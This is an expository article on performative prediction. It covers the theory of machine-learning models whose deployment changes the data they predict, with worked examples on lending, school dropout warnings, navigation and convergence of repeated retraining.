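# Performative prediction: learning when the deployed model changes its own target

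## How a deployed model changes the data it is judged on

Performative prediction is the part of machine-learning theory that studies models whose use changes what they predict. In the standard example, a bank trains a model on past loans to estimate the chance that an applicant will default, or fail to repay. The model gives one applicant a high estimate, so the bank charges her a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes her payments harder to meet, which raises her chance of default. A year later, the bank checks the model against records that include a default its own pricing helped cause.

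*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with this case. The paper first came out in 2020 and started the field. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", does something instead of describing something.

The bank's model underestimates how often applicants will default, because its estimates are based on loans at the old rates and the same sort of applicant defaults more often at the new ones. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, note that the bank could perhaps fix this by making its predictions depend on the interest rate as well. They see a harder problem in applicants who may learn that a model exists and change how they pay their bills to score better.

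### The distribution map and performative risk

A model, in this setting, is a rule that turns a person's features x (income, payment history) into a prediction of an outcome y (default or no default). Its parameters, written θ, are the numbers that fix the rule, and training means choosing them. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is a score for how badly the model does on a single case z = (x, y). A common choice is the squared loss, the square of the gap between the predicted probability and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Average the loss over a whole distribution D of cases and the result is the risk:

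Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D.

Ordinary supervised learning looks for the θ with the lowest risk and takes for granted that D stays put whichever θ wins. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed D with a function. Their distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once the model with parameters θ is in use. The performative risk is then a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

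PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

The problem is difficult because θ determines both the predictions and the data, so changing θ to improve predictions on today's data may also change the data. The bank generally doesn't know the map from θ to the data, and it has records only from the models it has deployed.

Perdomo and colleagues give a toy case small enough to work by hand. Each person has one feature x, either +1 or −1. The outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 + μx + εθx, and the model predicts 1/2 + θx. Here μ is the link between feature and outcome that exists anyway, and ε is the pull of the prediction on the outcome. (It is also the sensitivity of this distribution map: the most the data distribution can move per unit of change in θ.)

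Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Under a model with θ = 0, which predicts 1/2 for everyone, people with x = +1 have a 70% chance of a 1. The best fit to those data is θ = 0.2, which predicts exactly 70% for them. Deploying that model raises the chance to 72%, so deployment alone makes the prediction two percentage points too low.

The new model's average squared loss falls from 0.210 on the old data to 0.202 on the data it produces, because outcomes that split 72 to 28 are easier to predict than outcomes that split 70 to 30, and that gain outweighs the model's error. So a low performative risk doesn't show that a model describes people well, since people may just have become easier to predict.

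### Features, outcomes and preferences

The simplest response is for people to change their features. The credit applicant who rearranges her payments does this, possibly without becoming more likely to repay. Strategic classification, the best-studied part of the field, covers people who spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision.

In other cases, the prediction changes the outcome but not the features. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) give the example of early warning systems that American school districts use to find students likely to drop out. A warning may bring a student extra help and so change whether she graduates, but it can't change her past test scores. Kim and Perdomo write the chance of a good outcome as p*(x, ŷ), a function of the student's features x and the prediction ŷ she received. This excludes strategic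 classification, because the model can't affect x, but it gives the theory much more structure. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting this kind of response, describes a narrower version from earlier work, in which the outcome changes only for people the model has misclassified.

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored public-school students in grades 5 to 8 on their chance of graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on nearly a decade of data. Almost 97% of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk. The 70% figure is ambiguous by itself because some of those students might have graduated anyway, while others might have graduated because of the warning.

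To separate the two, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues used the fact that the system cut a continuous score into risk categories. They compared students just on either side of a cut-off, who are nearly alike except for the label, and estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of on-time graduation by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. Because the interval includes zero, this common textbook example of a prediction that changes its outcome may have had no effect. A prediction changes an outcome only through what people do with it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on a score and kept no systematic record of what help followed, which could explain a lack of effect.

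Preferences can change too. A video platform predicts what a viewer will like and shows her more of it, and after some months she may want different things than she did at the start. Perdomo and colleagues list recommendations that shape preferences among their first motivating examples, as do Lee and Zrnic (2026) in *Partially Performative Prediction*, but neither group measured the effect. The bank can look up whether a borrower repaid, but whether a recommendation was good depends on the viewer's own verdict, and the recommendations may have changed the standard she judges by.

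The distribution map D(θ) doesn't distinguish between the ways a model can change its data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in their survey, *Performative Prediction*, that the map posits no mechanism. If clicks on cooking videos double after a new model goes live, D(θ) records the doubling, whether viewers have come to love cooking or the videos have merely moved to the top of the page. This is convenient for a theory of loss minimization, but the map alone can't show what happened to the viewers.

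### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction pushes the outcome towards the predicted value. The bank's estimate and the video platform's both do this. The platform gives a prominent place to videos that its model predicts a visitor will like, and that placement brings clicks. A self-negating prediction pushes the outcome away from the predicted value. When a navigation service reports a clear road, drivers switch to it and fill it up. In the toy case above, the sign of ε determines which kind of prediction it is. With ε = −0.1 instead of 0.1, the 70% prediction produces a 68% chance.

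In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) compare self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions in medicine. Hospitals use some models to predict which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. A high score triggers follow-up care, which works and keeps the patient at home. Other models predict death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

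Each patient the follow-up saved counts as a false alarm in the readmission model's accuracy figures, while each patient who died because treatment stopped counts as a correct prediction in the mortality model's. Kim and Perdomo describe the first case as a paradox of accuracy, in which a warning that was right when the school or hospital received it looks wrong once the help has succeeded. The mortality case seems more worrying to me, since the error statistics would give no one a reason to investigate.

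Retraining on such records can make the problem worse. *Actions Have Consequences* cites earlier work on feedback loops in which over-reliance on a model's predictions raised its false positive rate after the model was retrained on data it had made predictions about.

### What the basic model assumes

The 2020 framework puts few limits on how people respond, but it assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that the environment reacts to θ "as if it were the first model deployed". The same model therefore always produces the same distribution. If a model is deployed in March, replaced, and brought back in October, the October distribution has to match the March one.

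Real feedback loops often violate these assumptions. A borrower charged a very high interest rate under last year's model still carries the debt under this year's, and a viewer's tastes don't revert when the platform restores an old recommender. The assumptions are still useful because without them D(θ) would not be a function of θ alone, and performative risk would have no fixed value to minimize.

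Machine-learning researchers had long studied "concept drift", in which the data shift over time for any reason. Perdomo and colleagues remark that this generality made it hard to settle on a common language or objective. They avoided the problem by assuming that the deployed model alone determines the data distribution.

A recession raises defaults whichever model the bank uses, but the bank has some control over defaults caused by its own pricing, because a different model would have changed them. The two kinds of default can look identical in the bank's records, and the usual remedy for both is retraining on fresh data.

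Lee and Zrnic put both sources into one formula. At time t the data come from

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that changes for outside reasons and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its share of the mixture. At α_t = 0 this is the 2020 framework, and at α_t = 1 the model has no influence. They find that the two sources cause different trouble. Outside change makes the best model harder to keep up with, while the model's own influence can make it harder to find, even with a loss function that would be easy to minimize on fixed data.

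### From economic forecasts to machine learning

The problem predates machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit him with also observing that a monopoly forecast has a stronger effect than one of several competing forecasts. They apply the same reasoning to navigation services. A service that millions of drivers use shapes traffic, and a rival's entry would weaken its effect.

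In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani and, in a separate paper, Herbert Simon gave formal answers to the question of whether a forecast can change people's behaviour and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. Simon studied elections, where a published poll can draw voters to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (the underdog effect).

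Their argument can be drawn in a square, with the published forecast P, from 0 to 1, along the bottom and the result it causes, R(P), up the side. Forecast and result agree along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, where it can't be below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where it can't be above it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point will come true if published.

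Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a percentage point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, because some voters switch to the underdog. If the published forecast is 60%, she gets 55%, whereas a forecast of 56.7% would match the result.

Without the condition that the response has no breaks, a correct forecast may not exist. For example, if all drivers take a road when its forecast load is below half and avoid it otherwise, any forecast below half fills the road and any other forecast empties it, so every published forecast is wrong.

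Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 result refutes Morgenstern's claim that a correct forecast is impossible in principle, but it leaves much of his practical pessimism unanswered.

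Economics also supplied Goodhart's law, which Kehrenberg and colleagues quote in its familiar form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In their example, a family learns that a model uses the number of books at home to predict student success, so the family buys books. Goodhart's law covers people who aim at the measure, while performativity also includes people who aren't trying to fool anybody, such as drivers who clog a recommended road.

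Little of this reached machine learning before 2020. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list what the new theory changed. It replaces a central forecast about the whole economy with a separate prediction for each person, and these predictions affect the data in aggregate. Features as well as outcomes can respond to the predictions. The theory also drops the assumption that a perfect prediction is available, because a model with a limited set of parameters will usually make some errors. In Simon's election, a forecast that leads to the result it predicts is exact, but a model that retraining would leave unchanged can still make errors. Another model might do better on the data that its own deployment would produce.

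## The difference between a stable model and an optimal one

Retraining may leave a model unchanged even though another model would have had a lower loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. To keep the two ideas apart, Perdomo and colleagues use a measure of loss with two inputs, the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(θ, θ') = E[ℓ(z; θ')], where z comes from D(θ).

The first input to DPR(θ, θ') is the model that produces the data, and the second is the model being tested. If the bank lends for a year under θ, DPR(θ, θ') is the average loss that θ' would have had on that year's records. When both inputs are the same model, DPR equals the performative risk, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

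A performatively stable model, θ_PS, has the lowest loss of any model on the data that θ_PS produces:

DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) ≤ DPR(θ_PS, θ') for every θ'.

A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest loss when each model faces its own data:

DPR(θ_PO, θ_PO) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) for every θ.

The bank's model is stable if refitting it on the records from a year of lending with it gives the same model back. It is optimal if the bank could not have had a lower loss by lending with a different model that year.

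Both definitions reduce to the ordinary best fit when the model has no influence on the data. Otherwise, neither implies the other. An optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, but a stable model may not exist. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a forecast θ between 0 and 1, where the outcome is always 0 if θ is 1/2 or more and always 1 if it is less. No forecast is stable, because each produces data that a different forecast would fit better, as with the road that fills up whenever its forecast load is low. The optimal forecast is θ = 1/2, where the squared loss reaches its lowest value, 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the loss is continuous and convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, the set of possible parameters is closed and bounded, and the data shift only gradually as the parameters change.

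### The coin example in numbers

The toy case from the previous section, which Perdomo and colleagues present as a biased coin, has one stable model and a different optimal one. With the chance of a 1 at 1/2 + μx + εθx and the prediction at 1/2 + θx, the average squared loss is

DPR(θ, θ') = 1/4 − 2(μ + εθ)θ' + θ'².

For a fixed θ, this is lowest at θ' = μ + εθ. A stable model therefore satisfies θ = μ + εθ, so θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε). Setting θ' = θ before minimizing gives the optimal model, θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε), for ε below 1/2.

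If μ is still 0.2 but the prediction affects the outcome more strongly, with ε = 0.25, the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ².

| Model | Prediction for x = +1 | Share of 1s once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted without feedback, θ = 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable, θ = 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model is calibrated on the data that results from deploying it, meaning that its predicted chances match how often a 1 occurs. The optimal model overstates the effect of the feature, predicting 0.4 when the effect it creates is 0.3, but its loss is lower than the stable model's.

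To see why, write a = μ + εθ for the effect that the feature really has once θ is in use. The performative risk then splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = (1/4 − a²) + (θ − a)².

The first part is the loss that a forecaster who knew the true chances would still have. It shrinks as outcomes become more lopsided. The second part is the penalty for being wrong about the effect. For the stable model, the first part is 0.179 and the second is 0. The optimal model overstates the effect, which adds a penalty of 0.010, but its outcomes are more predictable, which lowers the first part by 0.019 to 0.160.

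When the prediction is self-negating, the optimal model errs in the opposite direction. At ε = −0.25 the stable model is θ = 0.16 and the optimal one is θ = 0.133, which understates a true effect of 0.167. A stronger prediction would push outcomes back towards an even split, where they are hardest to predict.

### Why stability is easier to check

One deployment is enough to test for stability. In the test Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the deployer collects data under the current model, fits the best model to those data, and checks whether the current model does at least as well on them. This works because the deployer can calculate any candidate model's loss on data it already has, as a bank can with last year's loan records.

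The bank can't tell from the same records what loss another model would have after its own deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is a property of a single model, whereas certifying an optimum requires comparing all possible models, each on its own data. The losses can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each model the bank could deploy and a column for each model it could test. One deployment fills in a whole row, but the optimum is the lowest value on the diagonal, and each row contains only one diagonal square.

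Retraining on current data can even move a model away from the optimum. Suppose the optimal coin model, θ = 0.4, is deployed. An analyst refits it and finds that θ = 0.3 would have had a loss of 0.160 on the current data, compared with 0.170 for the deployed model. When she switches to θ = 0.3, the true effect falls from 0.3 to 0.275, and the new model's loss on the resulting data is 0.175, higher than the 0.170 of the model it replaced.

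Retraining doesn't change a stable model, and it gives no sign of whether a better model exists. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares stable models to an online echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and can't tell whether those ideas would hold up elsewhere. Finding the optimal model requires either experiments with other models or an explicit model of how the world responds, and a later section covers both.

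### Learning and steering

Let φ be the model now in use. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the performative risk of a new model θ in two:

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

The first term measures how well θ fits today's data, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering it "learning". The term in brackets is the change in θ's loss when deploying θ shifts the data. Lowering this second term is "steering", which means reducing the loss by making people or outcomes easier to predict.

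In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the first term from 0.179 to 0.197, because the new model fits the existing data worse. The second term falls from zero to −0.027, which brings the total down to 0.170. The improvement comes entirely from steering, which also makes up for the worse fit.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes two ways a firm could choose a model. It can train on historical data, in which case it can gain only from learning. It can also compare models by their results after deployment, for instance in randomized trials, or model people's reactions in advance. The second approach lets the firm gain from steering people's behavior as well as from learning, even if nobody at the firm intends to steer anyone. If one version of a recommender makes viewers' habits more regular, its predictions will look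 better in the trial, and the firm has a reason to keep it.

The running example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch a channel. The platform could reward creators for making similar videos every week, so that audience figures vary less. It could also recommend addictive videos to increase viewing.

### How far apart the two models can be

When feedback is weak, the stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

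distance between θ_PO and θ_PS ≤ 2Lε/γ.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. L is the loss's Lipschitz constant in the data, the most the loss on a case can change per unit change in that case's features and outcome. The loss's strong convexity constant, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in the parameters. At a distance d from the best fit, the average loss is at least γd²/2 higher than at the best fit.

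Let d be the distance between the two models. The stable model is the best fit to its own data, so the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least γd²/2. But the optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Moving from the stable model's data to the optimal model's data must therefore reduce the optimal model's loss by at least γd²/2. The two datasets are at most εd apart, so the move can change the loss by at most Lεd. Hence γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives the bound d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

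In the coin example γ = 2. If θ stays between 0 and 0.5, so that every prediction is a valid probability, then L = 1, and the bound for ε = 0.25 is 0.25. The true distance is 0.133. Someone who knew only the stable model, 0.267, could conclude only that the optimum was between 0.017 and 0.5, which is almost the whole range. With ε = 0.025 the bound shrinks to 0.025, which is tight enough to be informative. When feedback is that weak, a deployer could use the stable model and lose little.

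### When the stable model is the worst one

Miller and colleagues show that L is often large enough to make the bound useless, and that the stable model can then be the worst possible one. In their example, the data are a single number, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, where β sets how strongly the data affect the best choice of θ.

A bus company can illustrate the construction. It runs θ buses an hour, up to a maximum of ten, and each bus attracts z riders. Fare income is θz and the running cost is θ²/2, so the loss is cost minus income, or θ²/2 − θz (β = γ = 1). More frequent service attracts more riders per bus, with z = 0.75θ.

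If the company runs no buses, it has no riders, so running none looks best in its data. Zero is the only stable choice. But the profit from running θ buses, once riders have responded, is 0.25θ², so zero is the worst choice and ten, the most the company can run, is the best, with a profit of 25. If the company could run up to 100, the gap in profit between the stable choice and the best one would be 2,500. Miller and colleagues prove in this way that the gap between a stable model and an optimal one has no upper limit. The distance bound doesn't help here, because it is 15 and the whole range is only ten wide.

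Retraining makes the bus company worse off. At ten buses an hour, each bus attracts 7.5 riders and the company's profit is 25. If riders per bus stayed the same, running 7.5 buses an hour would raise profit to 28.1. The company makes that cut, but riders per bus fall to 5.6 and profit drops to 14.1. Each further round of retraining cuts the service by another quarter, and the latest data support every cut. The sensitivity is low enough to meet a condition, explained in the next section, under which retraining settles. Here it settles on running no buses, which is the worst choice.

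This loss is a profit calculation, but the coin can behave the same way under squared loss, which measures prediction error. Suppose the feature initially has no relation to the outcome (μ = 0), the prediction affects the outcome very strongly (ε = 0.9), and θ can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The stable model predicts 50% for everyone. It is perfectly calibrated, but its loss of 0.25 is the highest of any model in the range. With θ = 0.5, the model predicts 100% for people with x = +1 and 0% for the rest. The outcome then occurs for 95% of the first group and 5% of the second, and the loss is 0.05. The gap is limited here because the squared error of a probability can't exceed 1, and few real predictions can affect outcomes this strongly.

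### Whom a low loss serves

In this last example, the feature could be a random letter printed on a loan application. If a 1 means that the borrower repays, deploying the optimal model gives half of a group of people with identical prospects a 95% chance of repaying and the other half a 5% chance. The average repayment rate stays the same, and the only gain is that the lender can better predict who will repay.

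Performative risk measures only what the loss function measures, which in ordinary supervised learning is prediction error. A school's dropout model would have an equally low error whether the students it flagged reliably graduated after getting help or reliably dropped out, as long as it predicted the outcome correctly. Stability does not protect the people a model scores either. A bank's model may correctly predict defaults that the bank's own high interest rates cause, and retraining would not change it.

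Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss 2018 research by Liu and colleagues on the delayed impact of lending decisions. A default costs the lender money and also leaves the borrower poorer, but supervised learning typically leaves out the effect on the borrower. Liu and colleagues found that standard fairness criteria, such as equal true positive rates across groups, may leave a disadvantaged group no better off in the long run than unconstrained lending would. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report a result on people who adapt their features to a classifier. The standard assumption is that these people all respond with perfect rationality. Of the performatively optimal rules under a broad class of assumptions about their behaviour, the rule for perfect rationality places the largest burden on them.

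Steering is not bad in itself. A school that warns of dropout wants to prevent it, and could choose a loss that counts students who fail to graduate. Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, so a deployer with a better objective could steer towards better outcomes. Prediction error is a poor objective for this purpose because it does not distinguish between good and bad outcomes that are equally predictable.

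### Performative power

A small forecaster whom nobody heeds can't steer, whatever its objective. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the most it could change people's data, on average, by any action open to it:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over the people u in U.

U is the set of people and F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as deploying a different model. For each person u, z(u) is their current data, and z_f(u) is the data they would have if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and "sup" takes the largest average distance that any action could produce. In the coin example with ε = 0.25, a firm now using the stable model could move each person's chance of a 1 by at most 6.7 percentage points, by switching to θ = 0. If dist measures the change in that chance, P = 0.067.

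An investigator chooses U, z and dist to fit the question. On the video platform, U could be viewers and z the hours they spend on radical content, or U could be creators and z the length and type of their videos. Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single change is a lower bound on P. The investigator doesn't need to know the firm's goal or define its market. Defining the market is often the hardest part of antitrust cases against digital platforms.

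A firm's power, P, limits how much it can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to data from any earlier deployment has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum. In the coin example this bound is about 0.27, but the true gap between the stable and optimal models is 0.009, so the bound is a poor estimate of the gain. It is more useful when P is close to zero, because the firm then has almost nothing to gain beyond learning. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price-taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price.

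Their analysis of competition links a firm's power to the kind of model it chooses. In it, several firms have the same loss function, each person picks a firm at random, and each firm chooses its best model given what the others do. As the number of firms grows, their models approach a stable one, while a monopolist, or a group of firms that collude, would choose the optimal one. In the coin example, a monopolist picks θ = 0.4, two competing firms pick 0.32 each, and ten pick 0.276, close to the stable 0.267. Competition brings these predictions closer to the true probabilities but raises the firms' losses. It would not help the bus riders, though. With four or more companies in the same set-up, each would benefit too little from the riders its extra buses attract, and the service would shrink to nothing.

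The same paper also shows that two competing firms bring each other's power to zero under strong assumptions: their services must be perfect substitutes, and each firm can consider only models that don't lose it money. Real platforms rarely face such a close rival, so their power has to be measured. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment to measure it for online search, which a later section discusses with other field evidence.

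## When repeated retraining converges, cycles or diverges

Most deployers who end up with a stable model get there by retraining. Write G(θ) for the model that best fits the data θ produced:

G(θ) = the θ' with the lowest DPR(θ, θ').

Repeated retraining starts from some model θ₀, deploys θ₁ = G(θ₀), then θ₂ = G(θ₁), and so on. A stable model satisfies G(θ) = θ. The sequence may converge to such a model, cycle around it indefinitely, or move away from it.

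### Retraining a single number

In a simple example, θ is a forecast of a single outcome y, and deploying it makes the mean of y equal to 1 + bθ. The mean minimizes the expected loss ½(y − θ)², so retraining gives the new forecast G(θ) = 1 + bθ.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives an example with positive b, in which a platform forecasts how many minutes visitors will watch a video. Visitors would watch for one minute because of the video's quality alone. The platform displays videos with high forecasts more prominently, which adds b minutes for every minute forecast. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with negative b, in which a navigation service forecasts how much rain will delay a trip. If drivers ignored the forecast, the delay would be one unit (say, ten minutes), but forecasting a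 delay sends some of them elsewhere.

| b | Forecasts, starting from 0 | Stable forecast | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | converges |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | −5 | grows ever faster |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.667 | converges in shrinking swings |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | cycles |
| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | 0.455 | diverges in growing swings |

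The stable forecast is 1/(1 − b), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by b. If b = −1.2 and the service forecasts a ten-minute delay, so many drivers avoid the road that the trip takes two minutes less than usual. After retraining, the service forecasts a fast trip, the drivers come back, and the delay reaches 12.4 minutes.

### The 2020 convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

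ε < γ/β.

As before, a sensitivity of ε means that two models a distance d apart produce data distributions at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance. If one distribution is a heap of earth, this is the least distance the earth must travel, on average, to form the other. The condition rules out sudden jumps in the data as the model changes.

The strong convexity constant γ also comes from the previous section. It matters here because the larger γ is, the less a given change in the loss's gradient can move the minimizer.

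If a case changes by one unit, the slope of its loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β, the smoothness constant. Perdomo and colleagues require "joint" smoothness, which also limits how fast the slope changes as the parameters change, but the proof uses only the condition on the data.

The proof compares what retraining does to two models, θ and θ', a distance d apart.

1. The average loss on the data from θ' has its lowest point at G(θ'), so its slope there is zero. (This assumes that the lowest point isn't on the edge of the allowed range. The full proof covers that case too.)
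2. The data from θ are at most εd away. At the same point, G(θ'), the average loss on those data therefore has a slope of at most βεd.
3. That second loss has its own lowest point at G(θ). By strong convexity, its slope at any other point is at least γ times the distance from G(θ).
4. So γ times the distance between G(θ) and G(θ') is at most εβd.

Dividing by γ gives

distance between G(θ) and G(θ') ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and θ'.

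If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. There can't be two different stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. Each retraining step is smaller than the last by at least a fixed factor, so the models converge to a stable model. After t rounds, their distance from it is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the initial distance.

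Mathematicians call this a linear rate, and it can still be slow. If each round multiplies the remaining distance by 0.5, seven rounds reduce it to less than a hundredth of its original size. At a factor of 0.9, this takes 44 rounds, so a bank that needs a year of loan records for each round would wait 44 years.

In the one-number example, β and γ are both 1 and ε is the size of b, so the theorem covers exactly the cases in the table that converge. For the bus company in the previous section, the factor is 0.75, which is why retraining settled there. Changing the units of the parameters doesn't help a deployer meet the condition, because rescaling changes the separate constants but leaves εβ/γ the same, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out.

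### Smaller steps cure overshooting but not runaway growth

Full retraining jumps straight to the best fit on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues also studied repeated gradient descent, which takes one step downhill and then redeploys:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η × (slope of the average loss at θ_t, on the data from θ_t),

where η is the step size. In the one-number example the slope is (1 − b)θ − 1, so each step multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by 1 − η(1 − b).

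At b = −1.2 and η = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.1. The navigation service's forecasts now run 0, 0.5, 0.45, 0.455 and no longer swing widely. A half step averages the old forecast with the retrained one, which keeps the service from overcorrecting when drivers overreact to its forecasts.

At b = 1.2 the multiplier is 1 + 0.2η, which is above 1 for every positive step size, so smaller steps slow the growth of the watch-time forecast but don't stop it. The sensitivity ε is 1.2 in both examples because it measures the strength of the response and not its direction. A deployer who knows only that ε is above γ/β therefore can't tell whether smaller steps would make retraining converge.

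The 2020 paper proved that gradient descent converges, but only under a stricter condition. Even with tiny steps, its proof required ε to be below γ/(β + γ), which is 0.5 in this example, and it left open whether gradient descent also converges when ε is between that bound and γ/β. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that it does if the constant step is small enough and the stable model is not on the edge of the allowed range. They also showed that when ε is at or above γ/β, gradient descent fails on some problems whatever the step sizes.

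### What happens when a condition fails

For each condition they assumed, Perdomo and colleagues constructed an example in which retraining fails to converge without it. If sensitivity has no limit, a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. In their earlier example, where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is 1/2 or more and 1 otherwise, retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

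Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common, because doctors and schools often act when a score crosses a cut-off. They cite a jump in graduation at the cut-off in Wisconsin's schools, though the confidence interval for the estimated effect included zero. A cut-off also doesn't always make the whole distribution map jump. If students' scores are well spread out, a slightly different model moves only a few students across the cut-off, and the statewide data barely change. The problem is worst when many people share the same score.

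Without a strongly convex loss, retraining can cycle even when the response is extremely weak. Suppose a trader chooses a position θ in a share, from −1 (the largest bet against it) to 1 (the largest bet on it). Her own trading makes the share overpriced by y = εθ, and her loss is yθ. For any fixed nonzero y, this loss is linear in θ, so the best position is at one end of the range. If she starts with a small holding, she finds the share slightly overpriced and bets against it as heavily as she can. That makes it slightly underpriced, so she buys as much as she can. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 for any positive ε, although the position θ = 0 is stable.

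In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, a convex loss is enough for training to reach the best model eventually, and strong convexity usually makes training faster.

The third failure involves a loss that is strongly convex but not smooth, because its slope changes abruptly at a kink. The example combines a hinge loss, which is flat up to a certain point and then rises in a straight line, with a penalty for moving away from θ = 1. The data are again y = εθ. At ε = 0.1, retraining makes θ swing between 2 and −5, and similar swings occur for every positive ε.

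These examples show that no condition can simply be dropped from the theorem. They don't show that retraining fails whenever a condition does.

### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They took 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted, and described each by 10 features. People could game three of these: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. The lender fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large weights that made the loss strongly convex.

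After each deployment, every person shifted each of the three features by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered their predicted chance of default. These shifts did not change whether they actually defaulted.

Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. Among the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. With the paper's constants, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the threshold for ε was at most 0.027. Because the features had a standard deviation of 1, a person facing a weight of 1 would change that feature by only 0.01 standard deviations at ε = 0.01, which is very little gaming.

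Gradient descent also converged when ε was small, even though none of the tested values of ε met the 2020 condition for it. This shows more clearly how conservative the theory was. Its guarantees are based on worst-case constants, and the simulated borrowers' responses were milder than the worst case.

In a smaller version with two features, the models swung back and forth at a large ε, so retraining failed there by overshooting, as in the rainy-road example. Gradient descent also diverged at large ε in the main simulation, but its step size followed a fixed rule, and the one-number example suggests that shorter steps might have helped.

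The simulation says little about real borrowers, since the researchers wrote the response rule themselves. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that most experiments in the field combine real data with an invented response in this way. They give a practical reason: a deployer sees only the shift its own model caused, and people may take years to change their finances before they apply again. (A later section covers such delayed responses.)

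### How often to redeploy

The theorem assumes that the deployer sees the whole distribution after each round. For finite samples, the 2020 analysis required ε to be below γ/(2β) and the number of samples to grow exponentially with the number of features. With ten features and an outcome, ten times the precision would require 10¹¹ times as many samples.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed that obstacle by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model a little after each new case. The deployer can release the updated model after every case ("greedy deploy") or make many updates on data gathered under the same deployed model before releasing the next one ("lazy deploy").

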